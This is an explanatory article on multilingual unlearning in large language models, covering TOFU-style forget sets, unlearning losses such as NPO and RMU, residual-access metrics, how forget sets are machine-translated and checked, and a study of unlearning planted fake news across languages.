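# Multilingual unlearning and translated forget sets

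## What it means to unlearn a fact in every language

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses a chosen part of what it learned and keeps the rest. In large language models, the systems behind chatbots, that part may be a private person's details, the text of a copyrighted book, or knowledge that later turns out to be dangerous. Multilingual unlearning also requires the removal to hold in every language someone could use to question the model. Ordinary unlearning does not achieve this by itself. In *Cross-Lingual Unlearning of Selective Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, Choi, Min and Choo (2024) found that unlearning with English data alone left a model's memory of the same texts in other languages largely in place. They presented LingTea, the first method built for multilingual unlearning, which adapts its training to how well the model handles each language.

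### The model that never saw the fact

Unlearning experiments split the training data into a forget set, whose content the model should lose, and a retain set, whose content it should keep. In multilingual experiments, each set has parallel versions that state the same facts in different languages, usually translated from English. Choi and colleagues count unlearning as successful when the model forgets the examples in the forget set and keeps those in the retain set in every language.

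The cleanest way to find out how a model should behave after unlearning is to train a second model on the retain set alone. The unlearned model should behave like this retain-only reference model (also called the retrained model, the retain model or the oracle). A model that never read about a novelist can still sometimes guess the novelist's genre correctly, so an unlearned model should guess correctly about as often.

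Retraining from scratch would also be the ideal way to unlearn, because a model can't retain any trace of data it was never trained on. Developers seldom do it because they would need the complete training set and would have to pay for the full training again. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, put the cost of the data and compute behind a large model in the millions of dollars, whereas a typical deletion request covers a tiny amount of text. Multilingual training data adds to the difficulty, because leaving out an English article achieves little if a Turkish translation of it stays in.

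Most methods therefore train the finished model a little further, with a loss meant to remove what it learned from the forget set. A filter in front of the model would take even less compute, but Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues point out in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) that a filter gives limited protection once users have the model's parameters.

### TOFU and its forget quality

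Most of the later multilingual experiments translate one English dataset, TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning). Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors from attributes such as birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' professions, and write 20 question-answer pairs about each, 4,000 in all. Pretraining data contains nothing about these invented people, so the experimenter knows that a model learned every fact about them from TOFU. The experimenter fine-tunes a pretrained model on all 200 authors, then tries to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of them (2, 10 or 20 authors).

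This design makes the retain-only reference model practical to train, because it needs only a second fine-tuning run on the remaining authors and no new pretraining. It is also somewhat less realistic, because the model learns the facts late, from one short and uniform batch of questions, while a real fact may appear in many pretraining documents. Maini and colleagues accept this limitation as part of the design.

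They score an unlearned model on model utility and forget quality. Model utility is the harmonic mean of nine measurements on the retain set, real authors and world facts, so one very low score can reduce it sharply. Forget quality compares the unlearned model with the retain-only reference model, using a quantity called the Truth Ratio. For each forget question, this is the average probability of five wrong answers divided by the probability of a paraphrase of the right one, with every probability adjusted for answer length. A low ratio means that the model gives the paraphrased right answer a higher probability than it gives the wrong answers on average. For example, one of the invented authors, Carmen Montenegro, writes historical fiction. The paraphrase gives that genre in a reworded sentence, and one of the wrong answers gives "Romance" instead.

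The Truth Ratios of all the forget questions form one distribution for the unlearned model and another for the retain-only reference model. Forget quality is the p-value from a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. A high value means that the test does not detect a difference between the two models. Maini and colleagues use the customary threshold of 0.05, and Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, likewise treat anything above 0.05 as evidence of meaningful forgetting.

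On the forget questions, retain-only models fine-tuned on different shares of the authors scored between 0.77 and 0.99 when compared with each other. A model fine-tuned on every author scored about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ when compared with one fine-tuned without the last tenth. None of the four simple methods in the TOFU paper scored above 0.05 on the 1% split.

Forget quality has weaknesses that matter more when the test is translated. It is a p-value, so it measures the strength of the evidence for a difference, not how much knowledge is left, and it depends on the number of questions. A model that produces gibberish can pass, as Maini and colleagues warn, because it assigns equally low probabilities to right and wrong answers. Only its poor model utility reveals the problem. Cho, Hwang and colleagues argue in *Reference-specific unlearning metrics can hide the truth* that the score is highly sensitive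 to the choice of reference answers. A multilingual test needs separate paraphrases and wrong answers for each language, so the translator's wording also affects the score.

### The training losses

Let $x$ be a question and $y$ its answer. Let $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ be the probability the model gives $y$ during unlearning, and $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ the probability it gave $y$ before unlearning. Let $\mathbb{E}_F$ and $\mathbb{E}_R$ be averages over the forget set and the retain set. In *Simplicity Prevails*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) write the general problem as a forget loss plus $\lambda$ times a retain loss. The retain loss is normally the ordinary training loss, $-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, on the retain set. The methods differ mostly in the forget loss.

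Gradient ascent runs training backwards. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{GA} = \mathbb{E}_F\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right],$$

which lowers the probability of the right answer and has no floor. The model can go on reducing this loss long after the fact has gone, and it wrecks itself in the process. On TOFU's 1% split, Zhang and colleagues saw forget quality peak at the sixth gradient step and then fall off steeply. Gradient difference adds the retain loss as a counterweight:

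$$\mathcal{L}_{GD} = \mathcal{L}_{GA} + \mathbb{E}_R\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

Zhang and colleagues proposed negative preference optimization (NPO) to stop the collapse:

$$\mathcal{L}_{NPO} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_F\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

This loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight, $2\pi_\theta^\beta/(\pi_\theta^\beta+\pi_0^\beta)$, which equals 1 at the start and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. With $\beta = 1$, the weight is down to about 0.18 by the time the answer's probability has dropped to a tenth of its starting value. In a simple logistic model, Zhang and colleagues proved that gradient ascent moves away from the starting parameters in proportion to the number of steps, and NPO only in proportion to its logarithm. (Papers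 on NPO call the starting model $\pi_0$ the "reference model". It has seen the forget set, so it is a very different thing from the retain-only reference model.)

Fan and colleagues object that the starting model is a poor yardstick. It remembers some examples strongly and others barely, yet NPO tries to widen the gap from it on all of them, and so spends effort on examples that need hardly any. Their variant, SimNPO, drops $\pi_0$. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives it as

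$$\mathcal{L}_{SimNPO} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_F\left[\log\sigma\left(-\beta\,\bar{\ell}_\theta(y\mid x)-\gamma\right)\right],$$

where $\bar{\ell}_\theta$ is the average log-probability per answer token (a token is a word or piece of a word), $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\gamma$ is a margin. That paper runs SimNPO without any retain loss. Skow and colleagues add one and weight it four times as heavily as the forget loss, so two results under the name SimNPO need not come from the same procedure.

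Another family trains the model to decline. In its simplest form, Maini and colleagues pair each forget question with one of a hundred versions of "I don't know", $y_{idk}$, and fine-tune on those pairs together with the retain set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{IDK} = \mathbb{E}_F\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y_{idk}\mid x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_R\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

They also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the refusal and lowers the true answer in a single comparison, and found it unstable. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, nevertheless use DPO as their main method, with the forget loss

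$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_F\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{idk}\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_{idk}\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

NPO is this formula without the refusal term, apart from a factor of two. Refusal is appealing in practice because the model does not make up an answer, but it moves the model away from the retain-only standard, since a model that never saw an author will often guess fluently. Zhang and colleagues also found that training a model to refuse tends to make it answer "I don't know" to common-sense questions too.

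RMU, or representation misdirection for unlearning, works on the model's internal activations instead of its answer probabilities. One loss term pushes the activations at an intermediate layer away from their usual values when the input comes from the forget set, and a second term protects behaviour on the retain set. Skow and colleagues apply RMU at decoder block 7, counting from zero, and weight the two terms equally.

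### From one language to several

To unlearn in several languages, one averages the same kind of loss over them. Call the set of unlearning languages $U$, meaning the languages for which forgetting examples exist. In the form that Xiang and colleagues use, the objective is

$$J(\theta)=\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{\ell\in U}\left(\mathbb{E}_{F_\ell}\left[f_\theta(x,y)\right]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{R_\ell}\left[r_\theta(x,y)\right]\right),$$

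where $F_\ell$ and $R_\ell$ are the forget and retain sets in language $\ell$, $f$ is a forget loss such as those above and $r$ is a retain loss. When $U$ contains a single language from which the effect is supposed to spread, that language is the pivot.

Languages outside $U$ do not appear in the formula. They get no forgetting or retain examples, so any useful forgetting or damage there is a side effect of training in other languages. Because the objective is an average, each language's weight falls as more are added, from a half with two languages to a sixth with six.

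### One fact, several routes

TOFU contains the question "What genre of books does Carmen Montenegro predominantly write in?" Suppose a model learned the answer, historical fiction, from English examples only, which makes English the acquisition language. An evaluator can test whether the fact is still there by asking in English and scoring the English answer, by asking in German ("In welchem Genre schreibt Carmen Montenegro überwiegend?") and still scoring an English answer, or by asking in German and scoring a German answer ("Carmen Montenegro schreibt überwiegend historische Romane."). Skow and colleagues call each pair of question language and answer language a route, and they call it a native route when the two languages are the same.

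The routes test different abilities. To answer a German question in English, the model only has to retrieve the fact from the German wording, but to answer in German it must also express the fact in German. Skow and colleagues trained models from three families on the facts in one language at a time and measured how much likelier the correct answer became. The likelihood rose by 0.82 on average when question and answer were both in the training language, by 0.47 when only the question changed language, and by 0.09 when both changed.

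Free-form answers show the same pattern. Xiang and colleagues scored answers out of 100 with a separate model that judges whether an answer and the truth imply each other. A model trained in English scored 11 on German questions when it replied in German, and an instruction to reply in English raised the score by 61 points. Someone who tested only German replies would conclude that the fact had hardly transferred to German, even though a German speaker could retrieve it by adding one sentence to the prompt.

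### How much is left

Raw scores on different routes are hard to compare, since the model starts from different heights and some answers are easier to guess than others. Skow and colleagues correct for both with residual access:

$$R=\frac{p_U-p_O}{p_{FT}-p_O}.$$

Each $p$ is the average likelihood of the correct answer on one route, adjusted for length. To get it, one feeds the correct answer to the model token by token and records how probable the model finds each next token. $p_{FT}$ belongs to the model after training on the facts, $p_U$ to the unlearned model and $p_O$ to the retain-only reference model. Take an invented case in which the likelihood is 0.90 after training, 0.10 for the retain-only reference model and 0.34 after unlearning. Then

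$$R=\frac{0.34-0.10}{0.90-0.10}=\frac{0.24}{0.80}=0.30.$$

Unlearning has removed 70% of what training added, leaving 30%. $R = 0$ means full removal, and $R = 1$ means unlearning removed nothing.

$R$ can also drop below zero, when the unlearned model finds the right answer less likely than a model that never saw it. This is called overshoot, and it can itself be a sign that something happened to this fact. $R$ becomes unreliable when training added little in the first place. If the likelihood is 0.12 for the trained model, 0.10 for the retain-only reference model and 0.11 for the unlearned model, $R$ is 0.50, but the unlearned model differs from each of the others by only 0.01. In some of their analyses, Skow and colleagues therefore count only routes on which the trained model reaches at least 0.10 and exceeds the reference model by at least 0.05.

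Forgetting always has to be judged alongside retain damage, the fall in performance on the retain set. Skow and colleagues compute retain damage as $p_{FT}-p_U$ on retained facts.

### Comparing methods at equal forgetting

Low residual access in German is hard to interpret without knowing how far the forgetting went in English. Suppose one method stops after removing half of the English access, with $R = 0.70$ in German, and another removes nearly all of it, with $R = 0.40$ in German. The second method's forgetting seems to spread better, but the first might have reached the same point with more steps. The first will also show less retain damage because it removed less. Gradient ascent collapsed after its sixth step, which shows that results can depend heavily on when someone stops the run.

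Skow and colleagues use a rule to set the stopping point. For each unlearning language, they measure progress as the share of the original gap to the retain-only reference model that unlearning has closed. They test the model at short intervals and keep the first version whose progress averages at least 0.95 across the unlearning languages, with no language below 0.90. They then compare residual access in the other languages. This rule prevents a method from appearing to do little damage only because it has removed little knowledge, and it gives no credit for continuing to train until the model produces gibberish.

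The stopping rule controls only the languages used for unlearning. Gradient difference, when stopped by this rule, removed 99.7% of the access on the trained route. It removed an average of 110.5% on the native routes of other languages, where it pushed the right answers below their level in the retain-only reference model.

### Two kinds of held-out language

A held-out language is one that researchers test after unlearning but did not use for the forgetting examples. Papers also call such a language "unseen", and both terms cover two different situations. In one, the model learned a fact about Carmen Montenegro in English and German, then unlearned it only in English. German is held out, but it is also an acquisition language because the model learned the fact in it. In the other, the model learned and unlearned the fact only in English, so German is held out and had no part in either stage.

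Unlearning a fact is harder in an acquisition language, meaning one in which the model trained on the fact. If a model never trained on the fact in German, it can answer in German only by drawing on what it learned in English, so damaging the English knowledge tends to remove the German answers too. If it also trained on the German sentences, there is far more to remove, and unlearning in English may leave much of what it learned from them intact.

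Skow and colleagues ran both tests with SimNPO on the same three model families:

| Held-out languages | Training and unlearning | Mean residual access on native routes |
|---|---|---|
| Neither trained nor unlearned | Trained in one language, unlearned in that language | about 0.18 |
| Trained but not unlearned | Trained in six languages, unlearned in one of them | 0.72 to 0.88, depending on the model and the six languages |

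The table is not a perfectly controlled comparison, because the two experiments also differ in how many languages the model learned the facts in, but the gap is still wide.

Both situations can occur in the same set of results. Xiang and colleagues' English-trained model scored 93 on the forget questions in English and between 10 and 15 in Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. Unlearning in English lowered its scores in those four languages by 4 to 9 points, but they were at most 15 to begin with, and some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses. When they unlearned in one of the four instead, English became the held-out acquisition language, and its score fell by only 7 to 17 points from 93. The loss can be larger for other language pairs. A model trained in Turkish lost 55 of its 99 points after unlearning in English.

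Real deletion requests cover both information that a model learned in one language and information it learned in many. Maini and colleagues consider a private individual who appears in a single Wikipedia article and whose details a model would have learned in one language. Choi and colleagues use *The Little Prince*, which a model may have memorised in many languages.

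## How forget sets are translated and checked

The largest translated forget set is the Cross-lingual Unlearning Tensor, which Skow and colleagues presented in September 2026. "Tensor" refers to a grid of scores organized by the language in which a model learned a fact, the language in which it unlearned the fact, the language and wording of the question, and the language of the answer.

### Source text, languages and wordings

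Skow and colleagues take their English material from TOFU and LUME, a benchmark with invented short novels, biographies containing personal identifiers, and real biographies from Wikipedia. They use TOFU's 10% split, which puts 400 question-answer pairs in the forget set.

The set spans 174 language-script pairs. A language written in two scripts counts twice, as with Simplified and Traditional Chinese. Of these pairs, 27 are high-resource, 46 medium-resource and 101 low-resource, based on the amount of text available for training. The Latin alphabet is used in 121 pairs, including 77 of the low-resource ones, and the list has no Greek, Amharic or Khmer.

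Skow and colleagues also vary the wording. GPT-5.4 rewrote the English TOFU questions in up to 25 ways, for example by turning a question into an instruction that begins "Tell me". One of the 25 leaves the question unchanged, as a control. Not every change suits every question, so the 4,000 questions yielded 52,916 versions, about 13 each. Seven of the 25 types have also been translated into 40 languages. Only one of those languages is low-resource, so the set can't show much about how wording matters in the languages where translation is hardest.

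### Choosing a translator

Skow and colleagues compared nine large language models as translators, eight from OpenAI plus DeepSeek-V3, against NLLB-200, Meta's open translation model for about 200 languages. For each English question-answer pair, GPT-5.4 received the candidate's translation and NLLB-200's without labels and picked the better one. GPT-5.2-chat won 94.8% of these comparisons on average across 40 languages. GPT-5 won 94.4%, but on only 30 languages. The weakest candidate won 82.4%.

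The judge also graded translations from 1 to 5. GPT-5.2-chat led NLLB by 2.47 points on fluency, 1.99 on meaning and 1.59 on the consistency of the answer. Its smallest lead, 1.04 points, was on names and numbers, which matter a great deal in a forget set about people.

Beating NLLB doesn't make a translation good, as Skow and colleagues acknowledge. In Traditional Chinese the lead on meaning was 3.44 points, so NLLB cannot have scored above 1.56, and almost any competent translator would have beaten it. The judge and the winner also come from the same company, and a judge may give higher scores to a style close to its own. At least seven of the 40 languages, including Greek and Amharic, aren't in the final list, so the comparison covered at most 33 of the 174 pairs.

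GPT-5.2-chat then translated the records in batches. Placeholders, which were meaningless strings of letters and digits, replaced some of the English text, and the model had to copy them exactly and keep them in order. It had to translate everything else and preserve the relation between the answer and the fact. The published prompt does not specify what the placeholders protect, but not every name keeps its English spelling. One published Hindi example has the name of the invented author Kalkidan Abera in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi.

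### Automatic checks and the four excluded languages

Good data for judging translations is scarce in many of these languages, so Skow and colleagues combined four automatic signals. One is the score from COMETKiwi, a model that estimates quality by comparing the translation with the original text, without a human translation. Another is the difference between that score and the score of NLLB's translation of the same text, over 200 segments per language.

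For the third signal, NLLB translates the text back into English, and two measures compare the result with the original: chrF++, which counts shared words and short runs of letters, and a similarity score meant to capture meaning. Across 54 languages, the medians were 69.5 for chrF++ and 0.955 for similarity. The fourth signal is the share of question-answer pairs for which translation failed or returned a malformed record.

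For every signal except failed pairs, the cutoff is

$$c = m - 3\times 1.4826\times \mathrm{MAD},$$

where $m$ is the median score across languages and MAD is the median distance of a language's score from $m$. The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when scores follow a bell curve.

| Signal | A language gets a flag if the value is | Languages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| COMETKiwi | below 0.301 | 0 |
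| COMETKiwi minus NLLB's COMETKiwi | below −0.062 | 1 |
| Back-translation, chrF++ | below 42.8 | 4 |
| Back-translation, similarity of meaning | below 0.789 | 7 |
| Failed pairs | above 50% | 19 |

A language with two or more flags from the first four rows is excluded. Chokwe, Dyula, Fon and Tosk Albanian met this condition, and another three languages had one flag. In the published classification, which accounts for 161 of the 174 pairs, the 19 flags for failed pairs do not count towards exclusion. Exclusion only prevents a language from serving as a fine-tuning language, and all four remain in the list of 174.

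This screen can find a language that does much worse than the rest, but not a weakness that many languages share. The COMETKiwi cutoff is less than half the median of 0.768, and no language fell below it. Back-translation passes the text through two translators, so a poor result may come from the second one. That could explain why Tosk Albanian was excluded even though Skow and colleagues class it as medium-resource.

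### Smaller sets with human readers

*μ²-Bench* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers only 12 languages but adds human checks. It uses 250 invented people, each with a random name and 20 traits, such as a favourite fruit, a father's job or a childhood toy. This gives 5,000 facts and, across the 12 languages, 60,000 question-answer pairs. Models train on 200 of the people, and the other 50 are left out of training and used in a test for privacy leaks.

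Every trait takes its value from a fixed list, so Hwang and colleagues could settle the translation of each value before translating any sentences. GPT-5.4-mini translated the value, Google Translate translated it back into English, and GPT-5.4-mini checked whether the two English versions matched. If they didn't, the researchers repeated the process. Each value also came with a short English definition to prevent errors such as translating "March" as a walk instead of the month.

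Next, GPT-5.4-mini translated whole question-answer pairs. Its prompt fixed the word for the value but allowed any endings and particles the grammar required. The pairs went through the same loop of back-translation and machine checking, and then human annotators compared the back-translations with the original English. The annotators corrected the errors they found and repeated the cycle until every pair passed.

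The annotators caught errors that would have spoiled the test. One Chinese question about a man's biggest fear already mentioned death, which was the answer. A German sentence gave another man's favourite childhood toy as "der Drachen" (the kite), which Google Translate turned into "the dragon".

The second case also shows the limits of the procedure. The annotators were not native speakers, a weakness the paper acknowledges. Hwang and colleagues say "Drachen" can mean a whistle or a dragon, but it means a kite or a dragon. Their list of toys includes a kite and a whistle. If the toy was a kite, the German sentence was right and only the back-translation was wrong, but if it was a whistle, the German sentence stated a different fact. A German speaker could have told which at once.

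For *Multilingual Amnesia*, Dehghanpour Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) used Google Translate to translate TOFU and SeeGULL, a dataset of stereotypes about nationalities, into nine languages besides English. Native speakers read 100 sampled items per language, judged the meaning accurate and suggested only minor changes of style. Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues point out that the sentences are easy to translate because they are short.

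A sample of 100 questions is reasonable evidence about the dataset as a whole, but little evidence about the forget set. The TOFU experiments remove two authors, who account for 40 of the 4,000 questions, so a random sample of 100 would include one of those 40 on average. Checking all 40 in every language would take less work and would test the sentences the forgetting depends on.

Xiang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to translate TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. Their refusal training also required translations of about a hundred ways to say "I don't know". They anticipate the objection that machine translations follow the English too closely, and defend the closeness as a design choice. They argue that if every version expresses the same content in the same way, a difference between the German and Turkish results can't come from a vaguer or more complicated sentence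 in one of them. They add that real multilingual documents can also repeat sensitive information in closely parallel form.

This argument is good when the aim is to compare languages, but weaker when it is to predict what happens to facts that people wrote about separately in each language. A Turkish newspaper and a German one may report different details about the same person, and a forget set translated from German would miss whatever only the Turkish paper reported.

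### What a bad translation does

Suppose a forget set says that Carmen Montenegro writes historical fiction, and the German version translates the genre as "Geschichtsbücher" (history books) instead of "historische Romane" (historical fiction). The forget loss then lowers the probability of "Geschichtsbücher", an answer the model never linked to her. It does not directly lower the probability of "historische Romane", so the model may still give the right answer when asked in German. This follows from the form of the loss, but the sources do not measure the effect by comparing good and bad translations of the same forget set.

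The same mistake in a test question has the opposite effect. The model gives "Geschichtsbücher" a low probability both before and after unlearning, so the fact seems never to have transferred to German. In some analyses, Skow and colleagues set minimum scores for a route, which should remove many of these cases.

Experiments probably understate the damage from translation errors, because researchers often train the model on the same translations they later use for forgetting. If a German translation gives the wrong genre, the model learns that error and then forgets it, so the German scores look normal. In a real deletion request, the model has learned from text other people wrote, and only the forgetting examples come from the developer's translator, so any mismatch between the two weakens the forgetting.

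Names are a likely source of such mismatches. In examples from Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues, Google Translate treated the surname of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, one of TOFU's fictitious authors, as an ordinary word. It became "Al-Koweïtien" in French and "al-Kuwait" in Indonesian. In one example, a model that had unlearned facts about him in English still named his literary prize when asked in French. The changed surname may have helped the fact survive, but a single example can't separate its effect from that of the change of language.

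Hwang and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping every name in Latin letters in all 12 languages, even in Korean or Thai sentences. This preserves the link between the versions, but it may make forgetting spread more easily than it would in practice, since many Korean speakers would type the name in Korean letters.

The closest thing to a measurement is a Hindi experiment by Skow and colleagues, who unlearned facts using questions in Latin letters and answers in Devanagari. For the question about Kalkidan Abera's genre, the likelihood of the right answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001 when they asked in Latin letters, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when they asked in Devanagari.

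They repeated the comparison in 16 runs, with two model families, two unlearning methods and both directions of the switch, and tested 318 facts. They measured the rise in the answer's negative log-likelihood, which grows as the answer becomes less probable. The rise was 6.05 larger with SimNPO and 8.26 larger with RMU when the training and test questions used the same script. The whole question changes script, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the name. It does show that a change of script can determine whether forgetting carries over, even when the language and meaning stay the same.

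### News documents with human translations

A TOFU question usually gives the person's full name, but a news story spreads its facts over many sentences and may give the full name only once. To test unlearning on news stories, Skow and colleagues built a second forget set from LORELEI (Low Resource Languages for Emergent Incidents), a collection of texts for developing language technology. Their set contains 100 news documents from the web with human translations in English, Hindi, Spanish, Russian, Chinese, Swahili, Bengali and Vietnamese.

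The documents were translated by humans, which removes the doubts about machine translators, and were not written for an unlearning test. The versions are still parallel, so the set has the same limitation as the TOFU translations regarding independently written reports. Despite the collection's name, none of its eight languages is low-resource by the tiers Skow and colleagues use for their own list. Six are high-resource, and Swahili and Bengali are medium-resource. The evidence for the 101 low-resource pairs comes from machine translations that were checked automatically.

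Researchers in this field have used parallel text from the web from the start. Bronec and Helcl (2026) recount in *Thesis Proposal*, a paper for the student workshop of the ACL, the main computational linguistics conference, that Choi and colleagues used FLORES-200, a set of translated web articles. Bronec and Helcl plan a dataset that combines real facts from sources such as Wikimedia with invented personal details, and they want human annotators to review the translations.

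Bronec and Helcl intend to start with languages that include Czech, Slovak, Norwegian and Greek, because they can find annotators for these among their academic colleagues. Czech and Slovak speakers understand each other, and Greek has its own script, so these languages would allow a test of whether forgetting spreads more easily between similar languages. The first version would have 1,000 samples per language, a quarter the size of TOFU.

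## Fake news unlearned in English, in its own language, in both, and in twenty others

In most TOFU experiments, a model unlearns the same sentences it learned, or translations of them. Lu and Koehn (2024) ran a harder test in *Learn and Unlearn in Multilingual LLMs Safety* (first posted in June 2024 and published at the EMNLP conference in November 2025 as *Learn and Unlearn*). They trained models on false news stories in one language, then had them unlearn the stories from newly written articles, sometimes in other languages. A forget set half in English and half in the language of the false news removed nearly all false answers, but one in twenty other languages made false answers more common.

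### One hundred stories with a falsehood added

Lu and Koehn took summaries of 100 real news articles and added a falsehood to each. One story is about an exhibition of AI art at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. In the false version, a leaked report reveals that the AI hid symbols in some of the works to manipulate viewers. GPT-4o turned each true summary into 100 articles and each false one into 20, for a total of 10,000 true articles and 2,000 false ones.

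Lu and Koehn used NLLB-200 to translate the false articles into four high-resource languages (German, French, Simplified Chinese and Russian) and four low-resource ones (Javanese, Urdu, Hausa and Armenian). They then trained nine copies of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, one for each of these languages and one for English. Each copy's training data included the true articles in English, the false articles in that copy's language (its "acquisition language"), and 1,000 English questions and answers about the true stories. This setup imitates a training corpus whose filters catch false stories in English but miss them in other languages.

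A tenth model, trained only on the true articles, gave almost no false answers and can serve as a retain-only reference model. Because its score is near zero, the share of false answers left after unlearning is close to residual access, except that it counts answers instead of comparing likelihoods.

The test had one question per falsehood, which GPT-4o translated into the eight other languages. The exhibition question was what controversial discovery was made about the artworks, which already hints that there was one. GPT-4 then judged whether each answer contained the falsehood. As a check, people reread ten answers for each combination of training and question language without seeing GPT-4's decisions, and found no statistical difference between their judgements and GPT-4's.

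Before unlearning, each model repeated at least 60 of the 100 falsehoods when asked in the language it had learned them in. When it was asked in a different language and both languages were high-resource, the count often exceeded 40. Lu and Koehn write that every model gave at least 20 false answers to English questions. But they also report that the model trained on Hausa gave 82 false answers in Hausa and at most 11 in any other language, so the claim about English can't hold for every model.

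### New articles for the forget set

For unlearning, GPT-4o extracted the key facts from each true and false summary and wrote new articles from them. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, the new false articles had an average similarity of 0.28 to the old ones, compared with 0.86 among the old ones. A model that passes this test has done more than suppress memorised sentences.

The loss is gradient difference, applied to whole articles instead of answers, with the new true articles as the retain set and the new false ones as the forget set. Lu and Koehn describe translating only the forget set, so the true articles apparently stayed in English in most or all of the runs. If so, a run with a German forget set trained the model towards English text and away from German text. The model could then reduce the loss partly by avoiding German, whatever the articles were about.

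GPT-4o also rated answers about the true stories from 1 to 10, and Lu and Koehn stopped a run if these ratings fell by more than 20%. This limits damage to retained knowledge but, unlike the later stopping rule of Skow and colleagues, doesn't bring every run to the same degree of forgetting. How well such a limit works also depends on which languages it covers. In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), a benchmark of how far forgetting spreads, a model that had unlearned in Arabic with NPO scored 0.596 on retained facts in Arabic but only 0.030 on average in other languages.

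### What each forget set removed

When a model had learned the falsehoods in English, unlearning in English removed 94% of false answers, whatever the language of the question. The results varied more for falsehoods learned in other languages. The table shows how the number of false answers changed. Its last two columns exclude English and the language of the false news.

| Language of the forgetting articles | Questions in English | Questions in the language of the false news | Questions in other high-resource languages | Questions in other low-resource languages |
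|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −90% | −55% early on, then no further fall | −63% | smaller fall, with a rise in some languages |
| The language of the false news | +11% | −97% | little change | −84% |
| Twenty other languages | +30% | rise | +25% | +117% |
| Half English, half the language of the false news | nearly all removed | nearly all removed | nearly all removed | nearly all removed |

The first row shows that testing only in English can be misleading. After unlearning in English, a tenth of the false answers remained when the questions were in English, but almost half remained when the questions were in the language of the false news. More training did not help. This agrees with what Choi and colleagues found for English-only unlearning.

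The percentages are relative to starting counts that differ widely. From a start of 20 false answers in a hundred, an 11% rise adds about two, which is too few to support a theory, and a 30% rise adds six. The 117% rise may look larger than it is because models gave fewer false answers to low-resource questions to begin with. From a start of 11, it would add about 13.

The study's most useful result is that unlearning works with a mix of English and the acquisition language. The mix requires no more forgetting articles than a run in one language, because half stay in English and the other half are translated. Lu and Koehn add that broader mixes also work as long as they include both languages.

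A developer who wants to use the mix must know which language the model learned the falsehood in. Lu and Koehn propose identifying it by translating the false text into several languages and measuring the model's perplexity on each version. Perplexity is low when the model predicts the text well, and a value of 1 means perfect prediction. On the German version of the false articles, the model trained on German falsehoods had a perplexity of 1.21, compared with 2.21 for the original Llama 3. For Armenian, the values were 1.09 and 3.43.

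Values so close to 1 suggest that the model had seen these exact articles in training, but a developer would rarely have the original text. The method also fails on short questions and answers about the falsehoods. In the model trained on German falsehoods, perplexity fell from 14.65 to 6.94 on the German questions and answers but from 16.00 to 3.92 on the Armenian ones, so a developer relying on that comparison would wrongly pick Armenian over German.

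### Unlearning in a related language

If forgetting spread easily between related languages, a developer who had trouble getting good translations into the acquisition language could use a close relative instead. Lu and Koehn tried this with eight pairs. In the model trained on German, unlearning in Dutch removed 27 false answers to German questions. That model gave at least 60 false answers at the start, so Dutch removed at most 45% of them. Unlearning in the acquisition language itself removed 97% on average.

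Unlearning in Hindi removed only 3 false answers in Urdu. The two languages are very similar in everyday speech but use different scripts, so this result fits Skow and colleagues' finding that forgetting carried over poorly between Latin letters and Devanagari. With the pair of Simplified and Traditional Chinese, false answers to low-resource questions clearly rose as a side effect. Armenian was paired with Greek, a distant relative with a different alphabet, so that pair is a poor test of the effect of closeness.

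Lu and Koehn conclude that unlearning in a related language is not effective. Later studies find a larger role for similarity. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026), forgetting often spread between closely related languages but could weaken greatly across scripts. Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues found that similar syntax best predicted effects across languages. Xiang and colleagues found that a shared script, a shared language family and the amount of pretraining text all mattered. They saw the same pattern in a smaller version of their experiment on Google's Gemma 2.

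### Does the language of the answer explain the results?

Unlearning in English worked better for questions in high-resource languages, while unlearning in the language of the false news worked better for questions in low-resource languages. To explain the difference, Lu and Koehn looked at which languages the models answered in before unlearning. One answer could contain several languages. When asked about true stories in a high-resource language, the models used English in 89% of answers and the language of the false news in 3%. For questions about the false news, these figures were 62% and 30%. When asked about the false news in a low-resource language, the models often included the language of the false news in their answers.

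Lu and Koehn infer that a model answers questions in high-resource languages using knowledge that has spread across languages, and questions in low-resource languages using knowledge still tied to the original text. Unlearning in English would then remove the first kind of knowledge, and unlearning in the language the model learned the fake news in would remove the second, which would explain why unlearning in both works.

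The increase from 3% to 30% is good evidence that the falsehoods stayed linked to the language the models had read them in, because the models and question languages were the same in both cases. The high share of English is weaker evidence, because all the true articles and practice questions were in English, which could make a model answer in English wherever its knowledge came from. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) also reports especially high rates of unintended language switching in some models, including Llama 3.

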